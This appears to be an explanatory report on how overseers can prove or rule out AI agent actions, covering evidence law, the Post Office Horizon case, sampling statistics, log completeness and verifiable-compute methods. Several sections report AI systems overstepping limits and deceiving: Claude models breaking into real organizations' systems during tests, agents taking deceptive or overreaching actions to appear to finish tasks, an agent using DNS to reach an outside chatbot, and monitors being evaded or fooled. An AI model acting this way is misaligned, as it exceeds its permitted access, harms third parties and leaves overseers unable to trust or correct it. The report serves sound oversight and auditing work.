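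A log made entirely by a machine is often not hearsay, because the rules define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a satellite image on which Google Earth had marked a set of coordinates. The court held that the marker was not hearsay if the program had placed and labelled it automatically, but that a label typed by a person would be hearsay. An agent's transcript contains both kinds of material. The harness's timestamps are machine-made, while a manager's typed note that the legal department has approved an email is a person's assertion.

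A regulator can readily use a firm's messages against it, but a firm that offers the same messages in its own defence needs another basis for admitting them, usually Rule 803(6). Courts are wary of records that a party prepared with a dispute in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use its engineer's account of a crossing accident, given two days afterwards. The Supreme Court refused to treat the account as a business record because it was mainly useful for litigation, not for running the railroad.

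The likelihood ratio explains why this asymmetry is sensible. A firm has little reason to invent a log that incriminates it, so such a log is much more probable if the violation happened than if it didn't. If the firm controls the harness, a clean log is quite probable either way, so it is weak evidence. But the hearsay rules apply this caution only to people's statements. They don't cover the firm's machine-made log, even when the firm offers it in its own favour, so the other side has to attack the log's accuracy instead.

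### Proposed Rule 707

Model output can look like testimony, but it isn't a person's statement, so the hearsay rule doesn't apply when an agent writes that every test passed. Nobody can cross-examine the agent either. Proposed Rule 707 would fill part of this gap. The UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* explains that the rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. The judge would have to find that the evidence meets Rule 702's standards for expert testimony, meaning that it helps the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

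The rule probably would not cover the gateway's entry, since reporting a delivery takes no expert opinion. If the firm had a language model read the transcript and offered the model's conclusion that a planted sentence caused the leak, that would look much more like expert opinion, and the rule would require the firm to show that the model's method is reliable. This could be difficult, given how often the model readers in the Hearsay study missed false entries.

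Rule 707 is not in force. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The American Association for Justice called it too broad, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

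The advisory committee met on 7 May 2026 and recommended no action for the time being, and the committee above it agreed in June. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the advisory committee's chair, described a revised draft, plans for further study and the separate problem of deepfakes. LexVisio reported plans for a small autumn conference on the draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

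### The Post Office Horizon case

For more than a decade, British courts accepted a company's system of record as true while it was producing false figures. The Post Office introduced the system, an accounting program called Horizon built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should hold. If the safe held less, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted.

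Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system, the Law Gazette reports. The Post Office itself prosecuted over 700 of them, according to *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* in the Solicitors Journal.

In the hierarchy, a shortfall is a source-level fact, meaning that a particular figure came from a particular branch's account. A theft charge also needs evidence that somebody dishonestly took money, and in many cases the Post Office had no such evidence. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000, and the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. When the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, it noted that the Post Office's own investigator had found no evidence of theft, and that nobody had proved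 a real loss rather than a shortage generated by Horizon.

Fujitsu held data that could have helped. It kept an archive of the transactions entered at each branch, and the Post Office could request extracts, known as ARQ ("audit record query") data. The Post Office's contract covered a limited number of requests a year. In Hamilton's case the Post Office apparently requested none, and the Court of Appeal found the same in many of the other cases before it. Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors in Horizon, which the defendants were not shown.

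Such an extract might have revealed a fault that occurred in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. A worker there recorded a transfer of £8,000. The screen failed to close, she pressed the key again, and Horizon entered the transfer four times, so her accounts appeared to be £24,000 short. A list of transactions would have shown four identical transfers in a row, while a total would have shown only the missing money.

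On 16 December 2019, the High Court ruled on the Horizon system in *Bates v Post Office*, a case brought by about 550 subpostmasters. Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls in branch accounts and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert or change branch transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in bulk through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025).

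A log can be false even when it is written independently of the people it is used to check. The subpostmasters did not control Horizon, so it met that condition. The remote access left its records poorly protected against later changes, but three of the four Dalmellington entries were false even though nobody had altered them and none was missing. An overseer who relies on a mail gateway therefore also needs evidence that the gateway works, such as its fault history or a comparison with the receiving server's log.

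### The English presumption about computers

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made computer evidence inadmissible unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly. The Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail on these technical requirements, according to the Law Gazette. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section. From then on, the Post Office did not have to prove that its Horizon accounting system worked.

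Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that a defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that is hard to get without access to the system. Hamilton, for example, had little chance of producing Fujitsu's error log.

In a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing, the Ministry of Justice attributed the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that changing the presumption would not have prevented them. The record of section 69 gives this some support. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills had been working. Disputed convictions based on Capture, the faulty accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, also date from when section 69 was in force. Still, the presumption removed one reason for prosecutors to request the audit data, because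 they no longer had to prove that the system worked.

Reform has moved slowly. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Its proposals would separate evidence that a device records, such as a photograph or a text message, from evidence that software generates. *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025) instead suggested using three tiers and shifting the burden to the prosecution. An agent's transcript would be hard to classify under the ministry's division, because the harness records the text but a model generated most of it.

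In March 2026 members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption that computer evidence is reliable through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Under the text in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister said that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements. The sponsors withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to address the problem through the rules of criminal procedure.

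On 1 May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) warn of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The worry is reasonable because nearly every prosecution now includes some computer output, but the withdrawn amendment would have required proof only where somebody raised a reasonable challenge. The draft is narrower and concerns how parties separate hearsay from direct evidence when both come from one computer system.

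*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), the committee's next set of changes, mostly took effect on 5 October and left the part on hearsay unchanged. The presumption remains in place. In the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer fault could make their case without proper access to the system. The employee accused of leaking the file would have the same problem, because the firm accusing her holds the gateway's fault history and the agent's transcript, and she would need both.

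## Claims that an action happened, or never happened

Once the firm knows about the leaked email, it may want to claim that the agent sent a confidential file outside the firm, that the agent does this in about one run in a thousand, or that the agent has never done it apart from this one time. These claims need very different evidence. One authentic record can prove that the email went out, and a random sample of runs can support an estimate of how often this happens. To support the third claim, an overseer needs records written by a party that the agent's operator does not control, and those records must be ones that would have exposed any other such email.

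| Source | "It happened" | "It happens at about this rate" | "It never happened" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Only that the software reported a tool call, not that the call took effect | Yes, if the sampling is random and few events get lost | No |
| Random sample of transcripts | Yes, if the transcript is authentic and the tool's result is reliable | Yes, with a margin of error | No |
| Independent log that every such action must pass through | Yes | Yes | Yes, for that kind of action in that period |

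### Proving that something happened

The gateway's entry for the leaked email, with a hash that matches the confidential file, is enough to prove that the file left, even if every other record is missing. This requires only that the entry is genuine and that the gateway was working.

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests, in which its Claude models try to break into a practice target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which a model reached the open internet and broke into the systems of real organizations, three in total. The transcripts of those six runs are enough to prove that the break-ins happened. The two organizations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed them, so a lack of complaints would have been poor evidence that no break-in had happened.

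If Anthropic had read a random 1% of those runs, the sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

### What a random sample can show

That 6% comes from a short formula. Suppose overseers read a share s of all runs, choosing each run independently at random, and k of the runs contain a violation. They skip any given bad run with probability 1 − s, and skip all k with probability (1 − s)^k. So the chance that they catch at least one is:

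```
P(at least one) = 1 - (1 - s)^k
```

When s is 1%, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad run is 1% if there is one bad run, 63% if there are 100, and 95% if there are 300. A small sample will usually catch a common problem but rarely a single leak. The table applies the formula in reverse to a system with ten million runs, assuming that a reader always recognizes a violation.

| Bad runs among ten million | Runs to read for a 95% chance of catching at least one |
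|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 295,000 |
| 10 | 2.6 million |
| 1 | 9.5 million |

If one run in a thousand is bad, a random sample of 3,000 runs will still be clean about 5% of the time. Finding no bad runs in 3,000 is therefore compatible with a rate near 0.1%, which is 10,000 bad runs in ten million. After n clean runs, the upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

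A sample that contains violations can be used to estimate how often they occur. Six violating runs in 3,000 suggest a rate of 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%. Across ten million runs, that interval corresponds to about 7,000 to 44,000 violating runs. The range is wide, but an overseer can use it to decide whether the problem needs fixing this week.

Reviewers also miss violations. If a reviewer recognizes only half of the violations they see, 3,000 clean verdicts allow a violation rate of up to 0.2%, rather than 0.1%. The overseer can measure the share a reviewer recognizes by mixing known violations into the runs under review. Without that measurement, the calculation gives no upper limit on the violation rate, since a reviewer who recognizes nothing will also report 3,000 clean runs.

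### When independence fails

The formula assumes that overseers pick or skip each bad run independently of the others. This holds even if the bad runs are bunched together, say on the night after a faulty update, as long as overseers draw individual runs at random. It fails when they draw whole groups. Suppose all 100 bad runs belong to one customer out of a thousand equally active ones, and the overseers read everything from ten customers picked at random. They still read 1% of the runs, but their chance of catching a bad run is 1% instead of 63%. Similarly, head sampling keeps or drops a whole trace, so a run with 100 forbidden tool calls still gets only one chance of being selected.

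Whether a record is lost can also depend on the event it would have recorded. A telemetry queue overflows when an agent is unusually busy, which may be when it is doing something unusual. If an agent can tell which runs people read, its behaviour in those runs may not be representative of the rest.

A rate is also specific to the period and software that the overseers sampled, because a new model version or a changed prompt can alter it suddenly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI developers, from time-limited audits to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. An audit that covers only March can't support a claim about April unless somebody shows that nothing relevant changed.

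### Where telemetry is enough

Telemetry is enough for raising alerts, tracking trends, choosing which runs to read and estimating rates, because none of these uses requires a record of every event.

An alert only has to prompt someone to look. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. Waiting for an authoritative record would have delayed the response further.

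Telemetry can reliably show a trend only if the share of events it captures stays roughly constant. If recorded `send_email` calls triple in a week while the sampling settings and loss rate stay the same, the agent is almost certainly sending more email. To estimate a total, an overseer divides the recorded count by the sampling share. With random 1% sampling, 420 recorded calls, each from a different run, imply a total of about 42,000, give or take 4,000. Dropped spans lower the estimate, and comparing it with the gateway's own count for one day would show by how much.

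Triage, the choice of which runs people should read, is limited instead by false alarms and reviewers' time. Suppose 100 of ten million runs are bad, and an automated monitor flags 90% of the bad runs and 0.1% of the good ones. It will flag 90 bad runs and about 10,000 good ones. If staff can read only 1,000 of the flagged runs, picked at random, they will see about nine bad runs, or 9% of the original 100. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) finds a similar effect in an economic model of a regulator and a firm. When human reviewers are scarce, partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion rather than deterrence, and the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

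### Why an agent's own log cannot prove "never"

Reading every run in the log would remove the sampling error, but it would not fix the problem of events that never entered the log. Zhao proves this under a small set of premises about the audited party, which here means the agent and the team that runs it:

1. The audited party writes its own log and may sign it.
2. It may leave an action out, but it never logs an action it did not take.
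3. An independent writer, such as the mail gateway, is outside its control and accurately records whatever passes through.
4. A complete record contains every event of its kind in the period.

A further premise concerns approvals and matters only for claims about authorization.

Zhao defines a "world" as any full history of the period, including the records, that fits the premises. An auditor applies a decision rule to the records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

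The central lemma is that a rule that reads only an agent's log must return the same verdict for any two histories that produce the same log. For example, the claim might be that every email the agent sent in March had a valid grant, and the log might show two emails, a and b, both with grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent email c without a grant and left it out of the log. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

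The coverage corollary extends this to any log. If a violation could always have happened without changing the independent records, no sound rule can ever return "supported", even if the log is long and shows only good behaviour.

Seals don't help either. A seal covers only the entries that the harness wrote, so it is the same in both worlds and verifies in both, even if an outside party holds a copy of the fingerprint. Zhao states this as a separate corollary.

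Contradicting the claim is much easier than supporting it. Suppose the gateway's records establish that the agent sent email c, and the authorization server's log contains no grant for it and is complete for the period in which anyone could have approved it. The claim is then false whatever else happened, so the auditor doesn't need to check any more records. Contradiction requires only the grant log to be complete, and only for that period, whereas support requires completeness for every email in March.

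### Testing the premises

The premise that the audited party never invents an action is generous, since researchers in the Hearsay study made a harness invent one. Without that premise, more possible histories are consistent with the log, so it gives even less support to a claim that an action never happened. The log also becomes weaker evidence against such a claim, because an incriminating entry in the agent's own log could be false. An auditor would want to see the gateway's entry as well.

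It is riskier to assume that an independent system records events accurately. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, was outside the subpostmasters' control and entered one transfer four times. If a gateway duplicated entries in this way, its log could contradict a true claim that an action happened only once. If it silently dropped entries, its log could support a false claim that an action never happened.

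The second record could also lose its independence if a capable agent gained access to the machine that keeps it. Rein argues that overseers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, and treat the systems that record and display them as security-critical. Zhao's proof assumes that these systems are secure.

The coverage corollary applies only where a violation could have happened without changing the independent records. An agent on a machine with no network connection cannot send email, so evidence about how the firm built the system might support "never" without any log of emails. But a system may not be as isolated as its builders believe. In Anthropic's tests, the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic reports that neither it nor the outside partner that built the tests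 knew. An overseer who relies on a barrier needs to test it, for instance by trying to connect from inside, and to log traffic on the other side.

The argument's definition of soundness is its strictest part, because a single far-fetched scenario can block a verdict of "supported". Few businesses apply that standard. A clean log from a harness with a long record of accuracy makes a violation less likely, even if it can't rule one out, so "undecidable" doesn't mean that a violation is as likely as not. Zhao also sets aside sampling and materiality, the accounting principle that some errors are too small to matter.

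Weakening a claim often makes it easier to support. For example, a random sample of 3,000 emails from the gateway's complete log can support the claim that fewer than one email in a thousand broke the policy, if the overseer checks each email against the grants and finds no violation. A sample from the agent's log would not support the claim, because it could not include emails that the agent left out.

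### How auditors test a company's books

ISA 315, an international standard for financial audits that Zhao borrows from, distinguishes completeness from occurrence, the claim that recorded events happened. To test occurrence, an auditor picks an entry in the company's books and looks for outside evidence of it, such as a delivery receipt. To test completeness, the auditor starts with outside evidence, such as a customer's confirmation, and checks whether the books record the transaction.

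Zhao's teaching case includes a signed agent log that records three external emails, while the gateway lists four from the agent's account. An auditor who checks each email in the log against the gateway's list will find all three and might report a perfect match. Checking the gateway's list against the log shows that one of the four emails is missing from the log.

The fourth email doesn't yet contradict anything, because the agent may have sent it by a route that bypasses its log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until another record, such as the name of the program that submitted it, identifies the sender. Routinely comparing the two logs would at least reveal the discrepancy while such records still exist.

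### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's July review was meant to cover the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In a later assessment, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search missed a set of these runs. Staff came across the set in August while assembling files for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and their risks. It contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Because that run was not among the 141,006 transcripts in the original review, reading those more carefully would not have revealed it.

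Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is far better evidence than the July review, and it is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it is not proof. Finding all four known cases is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a method that misses half of all cases, and even that estimate assumes the unknown cases resemble the known ones, which they may not. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the first three incidents. The monitors would have missed one because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. The wider search did catch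 that incident, but it might have missed a similar one that nobody knew about.

The initial scan would also miss any harm that left no sign of internet access in the transcript. A log of outgoing connections at the edge of the test network, recorded independently of the harness, would have given more direct evidence on Anthropic's question.

### When audits change behaviour

So far the violations have stayed the same however many runs the overseers read. People who expect an audit may adapt to it, which would make a fall in findings hard to interpret.

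Suppose a violator loses 100 if an audit catches the violation. An audit always catches an open violation. Concealing a violation takes effort equivalent to a loss of 10 and cuts the chance that an audit catches it to one in five. If the firm audits 10% of runs, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 for an open violation and 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 12 for a concealed one. Violators therefore don't conceal their violations, and people commit them only when they gain more than 10.

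If the firm triples its audits to 30%, the expected cost of an open violation rises to 30 and that of a concealed one only to 16. Now everyone who violates conceals it, and people violate when they gain more than 16. With 1,000 opportunities whose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 50, the results are:

| Share of runs audited | Actual violations | Violations found | Overseer's estimate (found ÷ share audited) |
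|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800, all open | 80 | 800 |
| 30% | 680, all concealed | 41 | 136 |

The extra audits deterred some people, and violations fell by 15%, but an overseer who scales up the findings would report a fall of 83%. The numbers are invented, and the pattern depends on concealment being cheap. If concealing cost 40, tripling the audits would have cut open violations to 400 and the estimate would have stayed accurate. In a related result, Jin and colleagues find that if AI makes it cheaper for firms to redesign their practices to avoid detection, the regulator needs more monitoring to deter them.

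It is less clear whether AI agents respond to audits in this way. Rein judges that current systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, since recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and telemetry. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the four break-ins. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from incidents that somebody discovered, so it would not include a well-concealed one.

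### METR's two reviews

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the tasks or to appear to have completed them. METR was "not aware of" agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

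METR's wording, "not aware of", fits the evidence. METR drew its incidents from public reports, companies' private disclosures and cheating in its own tests. The collection proves that the listed events happened, but it isn't a random sample, so it can't show how often such events occur or rule out unlisted ones. Claude had broken into outside systems in January, and Anthropic still hadn't noticed when the report came out. Claude did this to complete an assigned task, not to gain power, so the break-in doesn't contradict METR's statement. But it shows that evidence of a serious incident could go unread in a company's files for months.

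METR also tested the monitoring by having one of its researchers play a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic for several weeks, with access to internal systems. The researcher disabled or evaded the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because they need to reason in text to do hard tasks.

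The report's strongest reassurance was that METR judged agents lacked the ability to hide a large "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) from an active investigation by the company. If that is right, an investigation that finds nothing is real evidence that no large rogue deployment exists. A small one could still escape notice, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

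METR's October review drew on less evidence. It examined part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which argues among other things that severe, pervasive misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) unknown to the company is very unlikely in its models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had only the company's account of its own evidence and no record written by anyone else to check it against. Anthropic could veto publication, though the reviewers state that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

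Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

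In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the report's disclosures an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. The lack of alerts is not evidence that those agents behaved well, because no monitor was watching them.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardized claims about safety that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. The claim "Severe misalignment is very unlikely" doesn't specify which actions it covers, over what period, or what record would settle it. A narrower claim would be that no agent on a named test network opened an outside connection in August. An auditor could check that against a complete log at the network's edge, provided that someone other than the agents' operator keeps the log and that it covers every route out.

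## Claims about which model ran and how much computing was used

When the agent in the email example sent the confidential file, the telemetry recorded the model name that the provider supplied. That name doesn't prove which model ran, because a provider can bill for one model and answer with a cheaper one. Regulators have a similar problem when a developer declares which data it trained a model on and how much computing it used.

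Proposals for "verifiable compute" would let an outside party, the verifier, check such declarations without taking the developer's word. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four checks:

- The developer produced its declared models and outputs in the way it declared.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, have the properties that the rules require.
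- The known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work.
- Nobody has a large data centre or collection of chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

A developer who wants to break a rule needs to get past only one of these and will presumably pick the easiest. The best results so far are for checking declared outputs.

### Re-running a model's answers

Comparing an answer with one that a trusted copy of the model gives to the same prompt is an unreliable check, because the two often differ even when the provider is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

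The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. A tiny difference in a sum can then change one token (the word or piece of a word that a model writes at each step), and the rest of the answer may differ as a result.

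Karvonen and colleagues get around this by checking token by token. Models normally choose tokens partly at random, so the provider and the verifier agree on a seed that gives both of them the same random numbers. The check has four steps:

1. The provider runs the model and returns its answer.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer through a trusted copy in one pass, which often runs three to five times faster than writing the answer did.
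3. At each position, the copy gives every possible token a score, and the verifier adds the shared random numbers. The provider should have chosen the token with the highest total.
4. The verifier measures how far the provider's token falls below that total, and averages the shortfall over many tokens.

Suppose the highest total at one position is 7.31, for "send", but the provider's answer has "forward", whose total is 7.29. Rounding could easily explain a shortfall of 0.02, but hardly one of 3. In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

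Providers can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. The method distinguished a model quantized to 4 bits from the advertised one almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler saving, compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits. For one of the three models, it could reliably detect the smallest changes when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, but not when the comparison runs of the advertised model came from a mix of hardware.

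The method needs hundreds or thousands of tokens, which limits what it can show about the leaked email. After a minor change to the model, over 95% of tokens often still match the trusted copy, so a short tool call might look the same whether or not the model was changed. The verifier can establish that the provider's service runs the declared model, and from that infer that the model probably wrote the email.

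Other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its words. With *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider sends a compressed record of the largest values in the model's last layer. In its own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false positives, and its records took less than a thousandth of the storage of full ones. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed threshold did not work for small deviations such as quantization. Their own fingerprint of the internal values detected 4-bit models after two tokens.

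Internal fingerprints cannot, however, prove that the declared model wrote the text, because a provider can produce the text by some other means, run the declared model over it afterwards, and submit a perfect fingerprint. This saves no money, so a provider who only wants to cut costs has no reason to do it, but someone who wants to attribute an invented tool call to the model might.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) trained a reasoning model partly on answers generated by computers that the organizers did not control. It used TOPLOC to check those answers, then rewarded valid batches and penalized invalid ones. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. The verifier can check a random sample instead of every answer, because nobody knows in advance which answers it will pick.

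Engineers can also eliminate the numerical differences, though this can slow the server. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first widely discussed method for making outputs identical cut a server's throughput by about 61.5%, and later work reduced the loss to about 34%. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) avoids the loss by leaving the server's rounding unconstrained and recording enough about the hardware and software to reproduce every rounding step later. This works on Nvidia chips if the software avoids one class of operations whose order isn't fixed. *Vosti* (2026) instead uses machine-checked proofs that batching and scheduling never change the sequence of calculations behind an answer.

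A small difference in software could make an honest provider look dishonest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of a program that skips the random draw when only one token remains to choose from. If the verifier's program doesn't skip it too, the two programs will use different random numbers for the tokens that follow.

A customer of a closed model usually has neither the model nor the seed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes an auditor who likewise can only send prompts and read the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that if a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, no single reply reveals the switch. Its test is based on finding replies that are unusual for the claimed model under any legitimate settings the provider may have used, and its evaluation covers 143,955 replies from real services. Such a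 test could show a customer that a service sometimes uses another model, but not whether it did so for the leaked email.

### Attested hardware

A provider can instead run the model on hardware that reports what it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual design, a trusted execution environment, which is a region of a computer that even the operating system cannot read or alter. The processor computes a hash of the code and configuration loaded there. The verifier sends a fresh random number so that the provider cannot reuse an old report. The processor then creates a report containing the number and the hash, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. If the hash also covers the weights, the values that a model learns in training, the report identifies the model.

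*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety testing. The developer loads its model into the protected region, and the auditor loads the test questions and the code that runs them. Neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware signs the results, which go into a public registry, and users can later check that they are dealing with the model that passed. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations on such hardware with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organization.

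Physical attacks can defeat trusted hardware when the party being examined owns the chips. This is one reason *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) combines attestation with inspections.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier rely on mathematics instead of a manufacturer's key. The provider first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It then expresses each step of the calculation as equations and computes a short proof that weights with that fingerprint turn a given prompt into a given answer. The verifier can check the proof without learning the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that the same technique can cover training steps, and that checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, though producing one is the slow step.

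Karvonen and colleagues collected overhead figures for two earlier systems, a general-purpose compiler and zkLLM, which was built for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares zkLLM with a protocol that has lower overhead, in which the provider commits to the whole calculation and then reveals only sampled parts. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is intended for proofs of training.

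| What the provider proves | Model size (parameters) | Provider's time |
|---|---|---|
| One token, with the general-purpose compiler | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds |
| One inference, with zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| One pass through the model, with zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 to commit |
| Covered operations on a 512-token challenge, with zkLLMPoT | 0.125 to 13 billion | 16 to 131 seconds |
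| Sampled parts of a calculation, with the cheaper protocol | 7 billion | about 6 milliseconds |

At 803 seconds a token, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. The faster protocol is quick enough for ordinary use, but its proofs are about 3.4 MB, against 183 kB for zkLLM, and it misses errors in any part that nobody samples. The zkLLMPoT times are impressive for a 13-billion-parameter model, but they cover 512 tokens, and developers train language models on billions or trillions of tokens.

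A valid proof must also be about the right request. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampled proofs to models of up to 70 billion parameters, combines several requests into one calculation to save time. Proving that the whole calculation was correct doesn't show which part produced which customer's answer, so the verifier also has to match each prompt and answer to its place in the calculation. For the leaked email, a proof would need to cover the exact prompt that the harness sent and the exact tool call that came back.

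### Declared training runs

A training run can last months and involve thousands of chips, so a verifier can't simply repeat it. Shavit's proposal has the chips collect evidence while they work:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy, and the firmware saves or reports a hash of it.
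2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with the data in order, the settings and a series of saved checkpoints.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For every hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The two sides re-run parts of it on a computer cluster that both trust, so the inspectors never see the raw data.
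5. The inspectors check whether the training run followed the rules.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because the developer could otherwise load fake weights just before each one. The weights make a good fingerprint because two different training runs have practically no chance of producing the same millions of numbers.

Inspectors would need to check only a small fraction of an owner's chips to catch a very large run. Shavit considers a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations by an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming one snapshot every ten days on average. Spread over a year, the run would occupy about 4,000 of the chips, and inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of catching it within a month of its end. If the owner had ten million chips, inspectors would need to check about 6,000 a year for the same chance. Shavit also estimates that detecting runs of about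 10^25 operations anywhere in the world, among ten million chips three times as fast as the H100, would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

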